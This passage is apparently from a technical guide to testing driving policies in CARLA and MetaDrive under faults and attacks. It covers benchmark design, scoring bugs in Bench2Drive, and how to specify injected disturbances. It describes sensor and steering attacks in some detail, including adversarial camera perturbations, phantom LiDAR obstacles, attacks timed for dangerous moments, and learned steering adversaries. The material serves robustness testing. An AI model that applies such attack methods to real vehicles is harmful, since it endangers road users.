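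CARLA's main drawback is how much computing power it needs. To train a camera-based policy, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, ran 64 copies of CARLA on 32 graphics cards and collected 100 million samples in about six days. That is roughly 190 samples a second, or three per copy, including the time spent running and training the policy. Each copy used about 6 GB of graphics memory, and the copies crashed often. MetaDrive can produce a list of distances without drawing an image, so it can run much faster than real time on an ordinary computer. Simulators that model only the movement of vehicles are faster still. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, report their own measurement of 10.5 million vehicle steps a second on eight graphics cards.

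This speed helps with the baselines. At ten steps a second, SAC's million training steps would take 28 hours, and five seeds would take nearly six days. It doesn't help with a live operator, who needs the simulator to run in real time. Li and colleagues had people take over in both simulators when they trained HACO, so either would work. But CARLA can be set to pause simulated time while the policy computes. On a slow computer, the operator then sees the world in slow motion and has more time to react than in a real car. Testers should log simulated time against real time and discard sessions in which the two diverge.

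The simulator's version can affect test results. In late 2026, CARLA's documentation described version 1.0, which runs on the graphics engine Unreal Engine 5.8. The older line, which includes 0.9.16, runs on Unreal Engine 4.26. The move to the newer engine began with version 0.10.0 in December 2024, when CARLA's release notes also list a change of physics engine from PhysX to Chaos. The same false steering command may therefore push the car a different distance in the two lines. Fail2Drive, described below, uses a modified version 0.9.15, so comparing results with its published scores requires the older line. Anyone testing Autoware has good reason to start with 1.0. MetaDrive's version number should also be recorded, because it installs as an ordinary Python package and an update can replace it unnoticed.

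MetaDrive is good enough for comparing human-taught policies under false commands and false range readings, and it leaves more time for repetitions. Running a smaller version of the comparison in CARLA would then show whether the policies' ranking depends on the simulator.

### Roads and traffic

MetaDrive builds its maps from blocks such as straights, curves, ramps, junctions and roundabouts. The program picks a block, chooses its dimensions at random, joins it to the open end of the road, and tries again if the new block would cross an existing one. A random seed fixes all these choices, so testers can reserve one range of seeds for training and another for testing, as Li and colleagues did with their 50 training and 50 test scenes.

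The test maps are then new, but they consist of the same types of block as the training maps. To find out how a policy copes with an unfamiliar layout, testers have to exclude a whole block type, such as the roundabout, from its training.

CARLA supplies ready-made towns, so one precaution is to keep a town out of training and use it for testing. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) measured the effect of this in *PlanT 2.0*, using a planner that receives the true positions of nearby objects instead of sensor data. On 20 long routes in Town 13, the planner's normalised driving score was 28.6 when the training data included that town and 13.4 when it did not. Part of the drop is probably due to less varied training data, because almost 40% of the original data came from Town 13 and the researchers replaced it by repeating the rest.

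Other vehicles in the simulation usually follow rules such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which HAIM-DRL uses to predict the cars behind it. The IDM sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and how quickly that gap is closing. On an open road, a vehicle speeds up to its desired speed. Behind another vehicle, its target gap is a fixed minimum distance plus a distance that grows with speed, and the target is much larger when it is catching up. With typical settings, the target gap for a car at 15 metres per second is about 25 metres if the car ahead is going equally fast, but about 55 metres if the gap is closing at 5 metres per second.

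MOBIL, a companion model, determines when a vehicle changes lanes. It first rules out any change that would force the vehicle behind in the target lane to brake too hard. It then multiplies the acceleration that neighbouring drivers would lose by a politeness factor, and subtracts the result from the acceleration the driver would gain. The vehicle changes lanes only if the difference exceeds a small threshold.

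These rules affect the results of disturbance tests. A simulated driver that follows the IDM always reacts at once. If a phantom obstacle makes the tested car brake hard, the car behind usually brakes in time to avoid a collision, where a distracted person might not. Crash counts then understate the harm of needless braking. Testers can correct for this by recording how hard the following car had to brake.

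Replayed traffic has the opposite problem. The other road users are realistic only until the tested car does something the original car did not do, which is what a disturbance is meant to cause. Yu and colleagues took 800 scenes from 100 hours of video of real junctions and made the other vehicles repeat their recorded paths, because reactive traffic would have been slow to simulate and could behave erratically at busy junctions. In such a test, if the tested car brakes unexpectedly, the car behind may drive into it even when a real driver would have had time to stop.

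### Bench2Drive and Fail2Drive

Bench2Drive is the most common benchmark for closed-loop tests in CARLA. It contains 44 kinds of scenario with five routes each. Each route is only about 150 metres long and contains one scenario, so a failure points to a particular manoeuvre. The main measure, the driving score, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. However, models usually train on the same scenarios they are tested on, so a good score may reflect memorisation.

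In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested for this with 200 short routes in Town 13, grouped into 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road and traffic, but one uses a standard CARLA scene and the other changes one thing about it. The 17 kinds of change include an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian, hay bales blocking both lanes, and a construction site without its warning sign. They ran seven learned models and a rule-based expert on every route with three seeds. The table gives success rates in percent.

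| Model | Standard scene | Changed scene | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7 |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0 |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8 |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8 |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8 |

The average relative drop among the learned models is 22.8%, or 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 dropped the most even though it receives every object's true position, so perception errors can't explain its failures. It had learned to react to traffic cones. When the cones were removed and only the large warning sign remained, its combined score for driving and success fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++, the only model with LiDAR, drove into obstacles that were clearly visible in its LiDAR data.

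The drop in score depended heavily on the type of scene. Among the four strongest models, the combined score fell by 54% on average in scenes that called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a fully blocked road. It fell by 34% where the car had to steer around something unfamiliar, but by only 7% where it had to slow down or stop. Testing only braking scenes would therefore have revealed little of the problem.

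Fail2Drive changes the simulated world but leaves the sensors accurate, so it isn't a disturbance test. A tester can still use its paired design by running the same route twice with the same traffic and seed, once with the disturbance and once without, and comparing the two drives rather than averages over different scenes.

### A procedure for choosing scenes

The first step is to list the manoeuvres in which each planned disturbance could cause harm. A steering offset that is harmless on a wide, empty road may cause a crash in a roundabout.

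| Disturbance | Scenes in which it matters | Scenes in which it matters little |
|---|---|---|
| Steering offset | Curves, roundabouts, a car alongside | Wide, empty straight |
| False acceleration | Approaching a queue or a sharp bend | Open road |
| Phantom obstacle | Fast road with a car close behind | Slow road with nobody behind |
| Missing obstacle | Stopped car or cones in the lane | Clear lane |
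| Delayed readings | Merging, crossing traffic | Following a car at steady speed |
| Wrong position | Forks and exits | Long road without exits |

Some scenes from the right-hand column belong in the test too, because a policy may overreact. When Fail2Drive placed harmless objects beside the road, PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% slower, and PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox that wasn't in its way.

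The next step is to divide the scenes into three groups before training starts. The first is for training, and the second is for adjusting settings, such as the threshold at which a shield acts. The third stays unused until the final test and includes at least one town or block type absent from the other two. The same rule should apply to every policy. PlanT 2.0's main version, for instance, trained partly on Town 13, so Fail2Drive may test that model on new scenes in a familiar map.

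Testers then need to check that a competent driver can pass each scene. Gerstenecker and colleagues use their rule-based expert for this check, and its 95.3% success rate shows that almost all the changed scenes are solvable. But the expert knows where every object is, and its designers extended it to handle these particular scenes. One scene blocks the road with a wall showing a photograph of a road, and a person looking at a screen might well drive into it. If the test includes an operator, testers should also check that a practised human driver can pass each scene using the operator's display.

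The scene has to remain passable after the disturbance begins. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the limit in the RAIL experiments, needs 28 metres to stop. If a disturbance hides a stopped car until it is 20 metres away and there is no room to swerve, every policy crashes and the scene can't show which is better. Starting the same disturbance at several distances, from those where a crash is unavoidable to those where stopping is easy, is more informative.

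Tests with an operator also need longer drives. At 10 metres per second, a Bench2Drive route lasts 15 seconds, so the operator knows that something is about to happen. CARLA's official validation routes average 12.4 kilometres, or about 20 minutes at that speed, but current models do so badly on them (UniAD completed 1.4% of the distance) that a disturbance would be hard to notice. A workable compromise is to join several short scenes with stretches of uneventful driving and put disturbances in only a few of the scenes.

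### When the test software does the driving

Even well-chosen scenes can give misleading results if the software around the policy interferes. In *Comfortably Stuck* (October 2026), Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues report finding three such problems in Bench2Drive. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, but it describes each problem in enough detail for others to check.

The first concerns steering. Many models output a path, and a separate controller turns it into steering and acceleration. Bench2Drive's controller calculates one steering angle towards a point about 4 metres along the model's path and another towards a target point on the prescribed route. It uses the second angle if that angle is smaller or the car is far off its path. The rule is meant to smooth out noise on straight roads, but in some scenarios it replaced the model's steering in more than half of all frames.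 It can hide a model's drift, and can also cancel a swerve around an obstacle, because a swerve needs the larger angle.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues removed the rule and reran two well-known camera-based models on ten of the 220 routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76 and its success rate from 30% to zero. VAD's driving score barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49, and its success rate stayed at 30%. They also ran a program that ignored all sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the target point. It scored 48.57, within five points of both models' scores under the standard rules.

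The second problem was the target point's distance from the car. The median distance was 4.9 metres in the training data, but during the test it was 64.6 metres for UniAD and 16.6 metres for VAD. Commands such as "turn right" are tied to the same point, so the models also received them at different places than in training. Restoring the training distance raised UniAD's score from 19.76 to 26.06 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32.

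Ten routes is a small sample, and a success rate of 30% means three successful routes. On all 220 routes, with both corrections, UniAD scored 37.6 and VAD 46.2. Shi and colleagues list the models' published scores as 45.8 and 42.4, respectively. UniAD therefore seems to lose about eight points on the full benchmark, far less than the 27 it lost on the ten routes, although the scores come from separate runs. The steering problem does not affect every model. Of the eight that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested, only UniAD and VAD use the standard controller. It is unknown whether the other six also have misplaced target points.

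In a disturbance test, such a controller is an undeclared safeguard. If an attack on the camera makes the model steer off the road, the controller may steer back towards the route, which will make the policy look robust.

The third problem was the comfort score. Bench2Drive divides each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) and turning all stay within limits. The limits come from another benchmark, nuPlan, which recorded human driving ten times a second. CARLA's logs have twenty frames a second, but the software was still set for ten, which doubled the measured jerk. The software also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates appear 57 times too high. It smoothed the signals over too short a time and used the rate of turning instead of the change in that rate.

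As a result, a moving car almost always failed and a stationary car always passed. Across the eight models, the comfort score correlated with time spent stationary (r = 0.97).

| Model | Original comfort | Corrected comfort | Time stationary (%) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 45.95 | 37.21 | 47.64 | 46.18 |
| UniAD | 39.28 | 72.93 | 45.67 | 37.58 |
| SimLingo | 31.71 | 25.86 | 32.16 | 87.68 |
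| CaRL | 22.81 | 71.84 | 24.76 | 81.82 |
| PDM-Lite | 22.77 | 35.82 | 20.43 | 96.59 |
| TFv6 | 19.58 | 29.20 | 19.83 | 94.47 |
| Orion | 14.76 | 75.98 | 23.07 | 75.33 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.75 | 50.28 | 7.08 | 87.17 |

Fixing the calculation lowered the correlation only to 0.66, because a stopped car was still credited with a comfortable segment every second. The researchers then divided each route into 100 segments of equal length, so that a stopped car added no comfortable segments, and the correlation fell to 0.06. They chose the new measure to remove that correlation, so the drop shows that the change worked but doesn't by itself show that the score matches what passengers feel. A better sign is that models that drove faster than surrounding traffic were now scored as less comfortable (r = −0.69), as one would expect, although with eight models this could be chance (p = 0.054).

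Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found no sign of a trade-off between comfort and driving score when they used the corrected measure and compared models at the same speed, though eight models are too few to rule out a weak one. With the original score, the two had a correlation of −0.73, which had also made it seem that good driving has to be rough.

A disturbance test would be especially prone to the same mistake because corrupted signals often make a car stop, and a score that accumulates over time will keep rising while the car stays stopped.

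### Checks before the first disturbance

Most of these problems show up in an afternoon of test runs. The first check is to log the command at every stage from the policy's output to the actuators, with the shield off and no operator. If the command changes along the way, the tester should find the cause and either remove it or report it as part of the system.

A blind driver that follows the route at constant speed should then attempt every scene. Scenes that it passes can show whether a disturbance breaks a policy's steering, but they can't show that the policy was using its sensors. If the blind driver's overall score is close to the real policies' scores, the set of scenes needs to be harder.

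Testers should also compare the policy's inputs in the test with those in its training, including the distance to the target point, the number of readings per second and the units. If the inputs differ, even a run with no injected fault or attack contains an unplanned disturbance.

The measures also need testing. A car that circles at 10 metres per second with a radius of 50 metres turns at 0.2 radians per second and has a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, so any other result points to an error in units or timing. A parked car should be scored too, and any measure other than collision avoidance that gives it a good mark needs to change.

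The tester should also run the scenes with the injection code installed but the fault strength set to zero. The results should match those of clean runs, without the code, that use the same seeds. If they differ, the code itself may be adding a delay. If two clean runs with the same seed also differ, the simulator isn't fully repeatable, and a paired comparison can't detect effects smaller than that variation.

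### What simulation leaves out

Gerstenecker and colleagues write that robustness in CARLA isn't enough for the real world but is a necessary step towards it. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second is less certain for camera-based policies, because a model that learned from real images might fail in CARLA only because CARLA looks artificial. Newer versions narrow this gap. CARLA 0.9.16, for example, can redraw a scene from real recordings and show it from a slightly different position, so the view still fits after the car leaves its original path. But more realistic images don't make the other drivers or the tyres behave more realistically.

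Simulated actuators usually carry out every command. In a real car, the steering motor has friction and a limited speed, and the control unit may reject a message that arrives late or differs too much from the last one, so an attack that works in simulation may fail on a vehicle. An attack that fails in simulation may also work on a vehicle if a safety program responds to the unusual message by switching off the steering assistance.

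A hardware-in-the-loop test can show how the car's hardware responds to faults and attacks without putting anyone at risk. The car's real computers, and sometimes its steering unit, run on a bench while a simulator supplies the sensor data and the road. The tester corrupts the messages between components and measures how long each component takes to respond. The tester can then add those delays to the simulator for the large comparison.

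Testing on a closed track adds a real road surface, real tyres and the physical sensation of driving. A person in a fixed-base simulator only sees the car drift, whereas a driver in a real car also feels the pull in the seat and the steering wheel, and may react sooner. The driver also knows that a crash could cause injury. Track time is expensive, so it makes sense to repeat only a few of the simulated scenes, at low speed, with soft obstacles and a separate way to cut off the injected signal. If the car drifts as far as the simulator predicted and the operator takes over at about the same moment, the other simulated results become more credible. H-DSAC would be a natural first policy to test because it has already driven a real car on campus roads.

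## Specifying and injecting the disturbances

Once the scenes are ready, the tester has to decide what goes wrong in them. "A cyberattack on the LiDAR" is too vague to program or repeat, so the tester has to specify which signal changes, by how much and when. The cause can usually be left out, because the car responds to a two-degree shift in steering the same way whether it comes from a worn part, a loose connection or an intruder. The cause matters mostly for timing, since only an attacker can wait for a dangerous moment.

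### Where the disturbance enters

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) built AVFI, an early fault-injection tool, around the CARLA simulator and a policy that drove from one front camera. AVFI covered most of the places where a signal can go wrong. It could alter sensor data, imitate hardware errors such as flipped bits, delay or drop messages, and add noise to the policy's neural network. For each test, it selected a location and applied a fault model there.

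The results were preliminary. The clearest was that traffic violations per kilometre rose significantly when the policy's commands reached the car late. This is to be expected, since one of the delays was 30 frames, or two seconds, in which a car at 10 metres per second travels 20 metres. The design has remained more useful than the findings because it measured the effects on the whole car, not just on the network's output.

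The entry point determines which parts of the system the test exercises.

| Entry point | Example | What the test exercises | What it bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor | Mud on a camera lens | Perception and everything after it | Nothing after the sensor |
| Perception output | A car missing from the list of objects | Planning and control | Perception software that might have rejected bad data |
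| Observation vector | A false distance among the policy's inputs | The policy, and a shield that uses the same inputs | Perception and any earlier filtering |
| Command | An offset added to the steering | Any later shield, and recovery once the car drifts | The policy's response to bad inputs |
| Actuator | A steering motor that pulls to one side | Recovery by the policy or operator | Every check on the command |
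| Communication | A late or lost message | The timing of the control loop | Depends on the link |

Corrupting the raw sensor data gives the most complete test, but the result applies only to one type of sensor and one perception program. Corrupting the perception output makes it easier to compare different cars, but it assumes that the perception software would have let the error pass. In MetaDrive, the LiDAR distances go almost directly to the policy, so injecting a phantom obstacle there doesn't test whether perception software would have discarded it.

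The length of a delay is not enough to describe it. While a message is late, the car may repeat the last command, coast or brake. When messages resume, the software may process the old ones in order, which keeps it behind, or skip to the newest. Two teams that each report "a delay of half a second" could therefore have run quite different tests.

### Before or after the shield

Suppose the policy outputs a command to drive straight and a disturbance adds 0.2 to the steering. The shield averages the command it receives with its own safer command, which is also to drive straight. The car steers by 0.1 if the disturbance enters before the shield, but by the full 0.2 if it enters after, because the shield can no longer reduce it.

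A shield that only inspects commands cannot correct the later offset. A shield that also compares the planned path with the driven one, as RAIL's does, can respond once the car starts to drift, but by then the policy can respond too. Testing both positions shows how much of the protection comes from intercepting bad commands and how much from correcting the car's path.

It matters just as much whether the steering offset is added before or after the point where the operator's command replaces the policy's. If it is added before, it affects only the policy's command, and a takeover removes it at once. If it is added after, the operator has to steer against it and may overcorrect when it stops. A test that adds the offset only to the policy's command will make takeovers look more effective than they would be with a faulty steering motor.

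A related problem arises when a real car has safety checks that the simulator lacks. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, tested OpenPilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. On a real car, a separate interface checks OpenPilot's commands against fixed limits. The simulation didn't include this interface, so they kept their most careful attacks within its limits. They also ran attacks with larger commands, which the interface might have blocked on a real car unless the commands were corrupted after it checked them.

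### A specification that another team can repeat

For a disturbance that adds to a signal, the basic formula is

x′ₜ = clip( xₜ + mₜdₜ )

where xₜ is the correct signal at step t, dₜ is the error, and mₜ is 1 while the disturbance is active and 0 otherwise. The clip function keeps the result within the range that the signal can take. The specification has to fix d and m, and it has to say which parts of the system receive x′ and which still receive x.

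This table specifies two disturbances for a MetaDrive test like RAIL's, with ten steps a second. The numbers are illustrative starting points.

| Field | Biased steering signal | False obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Steering command, between the policy and the shield | The 72 LiDAR distances in the observation |
| Size | Add 0.1 on the scale from −1 to 1, towards the outside of the bend | The rear of a stationary car, 1.8 metres wide, in the middle of the lane 25 metres ahead |
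| Trigger | First step within 10 metres of the bend at more than 8 metres per second | First step above 10 metres per second with another car 8 to 12 metres behind |
| Duration | 20 steps (2 seconds), at constant size | 20 steps, or until the car is 3 metres away from it |
| Recurrence | Once per episode | Once per episode |
| Who can see it | The shield receives the biased command; the policy and operator see only the car's movement | The policy and shield receive the false distances; the operator and other traffic see an empty road |
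| After a takeover | The operator's own command arrives unchanged | The false distances continue |

With RAIL's steering range, an offset of 0.1 turns the wheels by about 2 degrees. If nothing corrects it, a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase travelling at 10 metres per second drifts sideways by about 0.65 metres after one second and 2.6 metres after two. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. The uncorrected offset would therefore take the car out of its lane within two seconds, but it is small enough for a good policy to correct.

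The false obstacle must stay in one place on the road, so the distance to it has to shrink as the car approaches. A constant reading of 25 metres would correspond to a vehicle driving ahead at the same speed, which requires no braking. At each step, the injector calculates the distance dᵢ at which beam i would hit the false surface and replaces the true distance rᵢ with min(rᵢ, dᵢ), so a real object in front of the false one remains visible to the policy.

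The tester should also check the false car's size against the spacing of the sensor's beams. If the 72 beams are spread evenly around the car, they are 5 degrees apart, or about 2.2 metres at a distance of 25 metres. The false car is narrower than that, so it changes one reading at most and may fall between two beams. If the policy does not react, the false car may never have appeared in its input, so the tester should record how many readings changed at each step.

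Whether the operator can see a disturbance depends on their position. If a phantom object is injected into the LiDAR data, a person in the driver's seat sees an empty road and may wonder why the car is braking. A remote operator whose screen shows objects detected by the LiDAR would see the phantom and might approve of the braking.

A recurrence probability is easy to misread unless the specification says whether it applies per step or per episode. In episodes of 1,000 steps, a 1% chance per step produces an average of ten disturbances per episode, while a 1% chance per episode produces an average of one disturbance every 100 episodes. The injector also needs its own random seed. If it draws from the same sequence of random numbers as the traffic, switching on the disturbance changes the traffic too, and the clean run is no longer a fair comparison.

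### Corrupted cameras and LiDAR

In *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022) altered camera images just before a driving policy's network received them. They first ran four driving tasks 30 times each without interference, and the car completed 96 of the 120 drives. They then repeated the tasks with four published attacks on image classifiers.

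The car completed 62 drives under one attack, 20 under another and none under a third, in which it turned right at once and left the road every time. It completed 97 under the fourth, one more than in the clean runs. That attack could shift the image by up to 80% and rotate it by up to 160 degrees, which should have made driving almost impossible. It was designed for classifiers and probably made little or no change to most of the images. Saving a sample of corrupted images would show how much an attack had changed them.

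Piazzesi and colleagues also corrupted the network. When they changed one random neuron to a value between −1,000 and 1,000, 4 of 20 drives succeeded, compared with 16 of 20 when they changed one random weight to a value in the same range. A network has so many weights that changing one rarely matters. This kind of fault tests the computer that runs the policy, so a comparison of training methods can probably leave it out.

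A second type of sensor doesn't necessarily protect the car. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues) attacked the cameras of Transfuser and Interfuser, two driving models that combine cameras with LiDAR. The simulated attacks included blur caused by sound waves, image distortion caused by electromagnetic interference, and small digital changes that add ghost objects. In closed-loop CARLA tests, driving scores fell by up to 99%, which was the worst result among several combinations, not the average.

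In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one sensor is more damaged than the other, or when only part of a sensor's view is unusable. They programmed eight camera faults, including mud, glare and motion blur, and five LiDAR faults, including a blocked sector and missing distant returns. Each fault has a map that gives every pixel or cell a damage value between 0 and 1. The severity K is the average of that map, expressed as a percentage.

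Their method, VG-SAF, estimates the reliability of each part of the camera and LiDAR data and gives damaged parts less weight. They compared it with TransFuser and with a model that always weights the two sensors equally, on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Each affected sensor had one fault, which lasted the whole route. The table gives driving scores out of 100.

| Method | Camera corrupted | LiDAR corrupted | Both corrupted |
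|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

VG-SAF scores 8.5 to 13.7 points higher than TransFuser, with a spread of roughly 5 to 7 points over three runs. The ranking is the same in every column, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the comparison does not include scores with undamaged sensors, so it shows which method drove best with damaged sensors, not how much the damage lowered each method's score. VG-SAF was also trained on this catalogue of faults. Training TransFuser on the same faults would show how much of the lead comes from VG-SAF's new way of combining sensors.

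K is useful for repeating a fault but not for comparing different faults. Equal values of K can leave the car with very different amounts of usable information, because a colour shift slightly alters the whole image, whereas mud completely hides a small part of it. Training used K values of 1 to 7% for a colour shift, 5 to 30% for mud on the lens and 100% for a lost signal.

### False objects, missing objects and old information

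Perception-output tests do not need to specify how a sensor produced an error. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car that had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five vehicles with the right of way approached from the left. A rule-based controller, with no human operator involved, looked for a gap and adjusted the car's speed to reach it.

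The injection software altered the information that perception passed to the controller. It could add a vehicle, remove one, hide a sector, rotate the positions of all vehicles, stretch or shrink their distances, or deliver everything late. Each specification gave the type of disturbance, its settings, its probability and whether it was permanent or intermittent. The study consisted of 8,695 runs with the software off and 9,661 with it on.

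The table gives odds ratios relative to clean runs. The odds are the number of crashes divided by the number of runs without one, and a ratio of 2 means the odds doubled.

| Disturbance | Odds ratio for a collision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missing vehicle | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 |
| Hidden sector | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 |
| Rotated positions | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 |
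| Delay | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 |
| Distance error | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 |

Missing vehicles were more dangerous than phantom ones. This is expected at a junction, where stopping unnecessarily usually causes only a delay. On a fast road with a car close behind, phantom vehicles might be more dangerous.

The results for individual settings are more informative than the averages for each type of disturbance. Removing or duplicating the first approaching car raised the odds of a crash about sixfold, while doing the same with the third car reduced them to a quarter of the clean value. Rotating positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but no leftward rotation had a significant effect. A delay of about 0.29 seconds had no significant effect either, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Testing only leftward rotations and short delays would therefore have made the controller seem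 robust.

These ratios understate the effect of a disturbance. For permanent disturbances, the software made one random draw at the start of each run and injected the disturbance with a probability of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50%. These probabilities average 18%, so about four out of five runs in the permanent group contained no disturbance. Clean runs crashed a little over 1% of the time, and runs in the permanent group about 5%. If the group's undisturbed runs crashed as rarely as the clean ones, roughly a fifth of its disturbed runs must have crashed.

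The same arithmetic casts doubt on another result. Nascimento and colleagues report that permanent disturbances reduced the average minimum distance to other vehicles by 1.73 metres, from 8.62. If only 18% of the runs were disturbed, the distance in those runs would have had to fall by about 9.5 metres, which is more than the original distance, so something else must have brought the cars closer together. The injection software may have changed the timing of the control loop even when it injected nothing, or the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way. Runs with the software on and the injection probability set to zero would distinguish these explanations. The collision results seem less affected, since the odds of a collision at injection probabilities of 1% and 5% were not significantly different from those in clean runs.

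### Random timing and the dangerous moment

At most moments in a drive, a brief disturbance does little harm. If an episode lasts 100 seconds and contains one dangerous period of three seconds, a two-second disturbance that starts at random will overlap with it only about 5% of the time. Random timing suits tests of faults, which aren't timed to do harm, but it requires many runs. It is a poor test of attacks by an adversary who can wait for the dangerous period.

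Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, decided when to inject faults by working backwards from accidents to list the situations in which each command would be dangerous. Accelerating, for example, is dangerous when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead and would cover the gap between them in less than two or three seconds. They injected false sensor data into OpenPilot when these conditions were met, which produced more hazards than random injection.

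Zhou and colleagues later applied the idea to OpenPilot's commands. In CARLA, false commands made a car accelerate, brake or steer as it travelled at 60 miles per hour towards a slower car. They counted following too closely, leaving the lane and stopping without cause as hazards. No hazards occurred in runs without false commands.

| Start | Duration | Size of false command | Hazards (%) | Accidents (%) |
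|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 seconds | Fixed | 39.8 | 22.9 |
| Random | 2.5 seconds | Fixed | 53.5 | 35.8 |
| Chosen | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 seconds | Fixed | 26.9 | 23.1 |
| Chosen | Chosen | Fixed | 76.6 | 55.0 |
| Chosen | Chosen | Adjusted to avoid notice | 83.4 | 44.5 |

Timing explains only part of the gap between 39.8% and 83.4% in the headline comparison. Choosing the start while leaving the duration random produced fewer hazards than choosing neither. For false acceleration, an attack had to begin late enough in the approach and last at least 1.5 seconds to cause a hazard. The attacks with a chosen duration could apparently last longer than the random ones. With adjusted commands, hazards from acceleration took five seconds on average to develop, twice the length of the longest random attack. A cleaner experiment would change only the start and keep the attack's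 size and duration the same.

Making the commands less noticeable increased hazards but reduced accidents from 55.0% to 44.5%. Testers who report only hazards could therefore disagree with those who report only accidents about which attack is worse.

The results also depend on the simulated driver, which responded to OpenPilot's warnings and to commands or speeds above set limits, usually by braking hard 2.5 seconds later. The adjusted attacks stayed within those limits, so the driver almost never responded and prevented only one hazard in 1,440 runs. A person would probably also notice the car drifting towards a guardrail, so the simulation likely underestimates human drivers in this respect.

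The attack also stopped as soon as the driver engaged, which makes the human look better because the driver never had to control a car that was still receiving false commands. A tester who adopts this rule should say so and run a second version in which the disturbance continues. Even with the rule, the driver's braking in the fixed-size acceleration attacks prevented 200 hazards in 240 runs but caused 160 new ones, for example by stopping the car in the lane. The driver could do nothing against most steering attacks, because the hazard typically occurred in under two seconds.

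For a human-supervised policy, it makes sense to run the same disturbance with random timing, to estimate the harm from a fault, and with chosen timing, to come closer to the harm from a capable adversary. It also makes sense to report the two results separately, since their average would estimate neither harm.

### An adversary that learns

Hand-written triggers only cover dangers that the tester has thought of. Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, instead trained an adversary by reinforcement learning to disturb the steering. As the tested car overtook six slower vehicles on a CARLA freeway, the adversary tried to make it hit one of them from the side. The adversary had no access to the policy's internals. One version used a camera, and another used only motion sensors.

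The steering command was

aₜ = 0.1( uₜ + δₜ ) + 0.9aₜ₋₁

where uₜ is the adjustment requested by the policy, between −1 and 1, and δₜ is the adversary's addition. The size of δₜ can't exceed a budget ε. Because each command keeps 90% of the previous one, even the largest budget, ε = 1, changes the steering by only a tenth of its range in one step. The changes add up, however. If the policy requests no adjustment and δₜ stays at 1, the steering reaches 65% of its limit within ten steps, or one second. The policy can cancel such a push exactly, but only by using all its authority in the opposite direction, which leaves none for driving.

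The adversary earned a reward for causing a side collision and lost reward for causing any other kind. It also lost reward for interfering when the car was not beside another vehicle, so it learned to act mainly during overtaking. Wu and colleagues report that it did significantly better than simple attacks, including one with random timing.

At full budget, the camera version of the attack cut the average driving reward of a camera-based SAC policy from 346 to 55 (84%) over 30 episodes. Some of that drop probably reflects less time to collect reward rather than poor driving, because reward builds up over an episode and the car usually crashed beside the first vehicle it tried to pass. Most of the drop occurred as the budget rose from 0.25 to 0.75.

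The comparison between types of driving system is more useful for choosing a test, because it shows that their ranking depends on the strength of the disturbance. CARLA's conventional autopilot followed its path accurately under small disturbances but became highly vulnerable to large ones. The SAC policy was less precise when the disturbance was weak or absent but coped better when it was strong. A test at a single strength could therefore favor either system.

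Comparing policies fairly is harder with a learned adversary than with a fixed disturbance. If testers train the adversary against one policy and use it on five, it may find that policy's weaknesses and miss the others'. Each policy needs its own adversary, trained for the same number of steps with the same budget. If an operator will supervise the car, the adversary should train with a driver model in the loop, since it may otherwise learn attacks that any person would stop.

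### How strong, how long and how unfamiliar

Testing a disturbance at only one strength and duration can make every policy look safe or every policy fail. For the steering example, a reasonable grid would combine offsets of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 with durations of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 seconds, in both directions where the road isn't symmetrical. The zero offset checks the injector. Testers can then plot each policy's success rate against the offset and see where it begins to collapse.

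The test should include intermediate settings, even though testing only the strongest would save time, because weaker disturbances are not always easier to handle. In the junction experiment, hiding a 50-degree sector raised the odds of a crash by a factor of 6.1 and hiding 60 degrees by 5.3, although the uncertainty is wide enough that the true order could be the reverse. Tao and colleagues found that errors in the planned path peaked when about half the data from both sensors was damaged, if the model had no way to discount bad data. A half-damaged image may be more misleading than one that is obviously useless.

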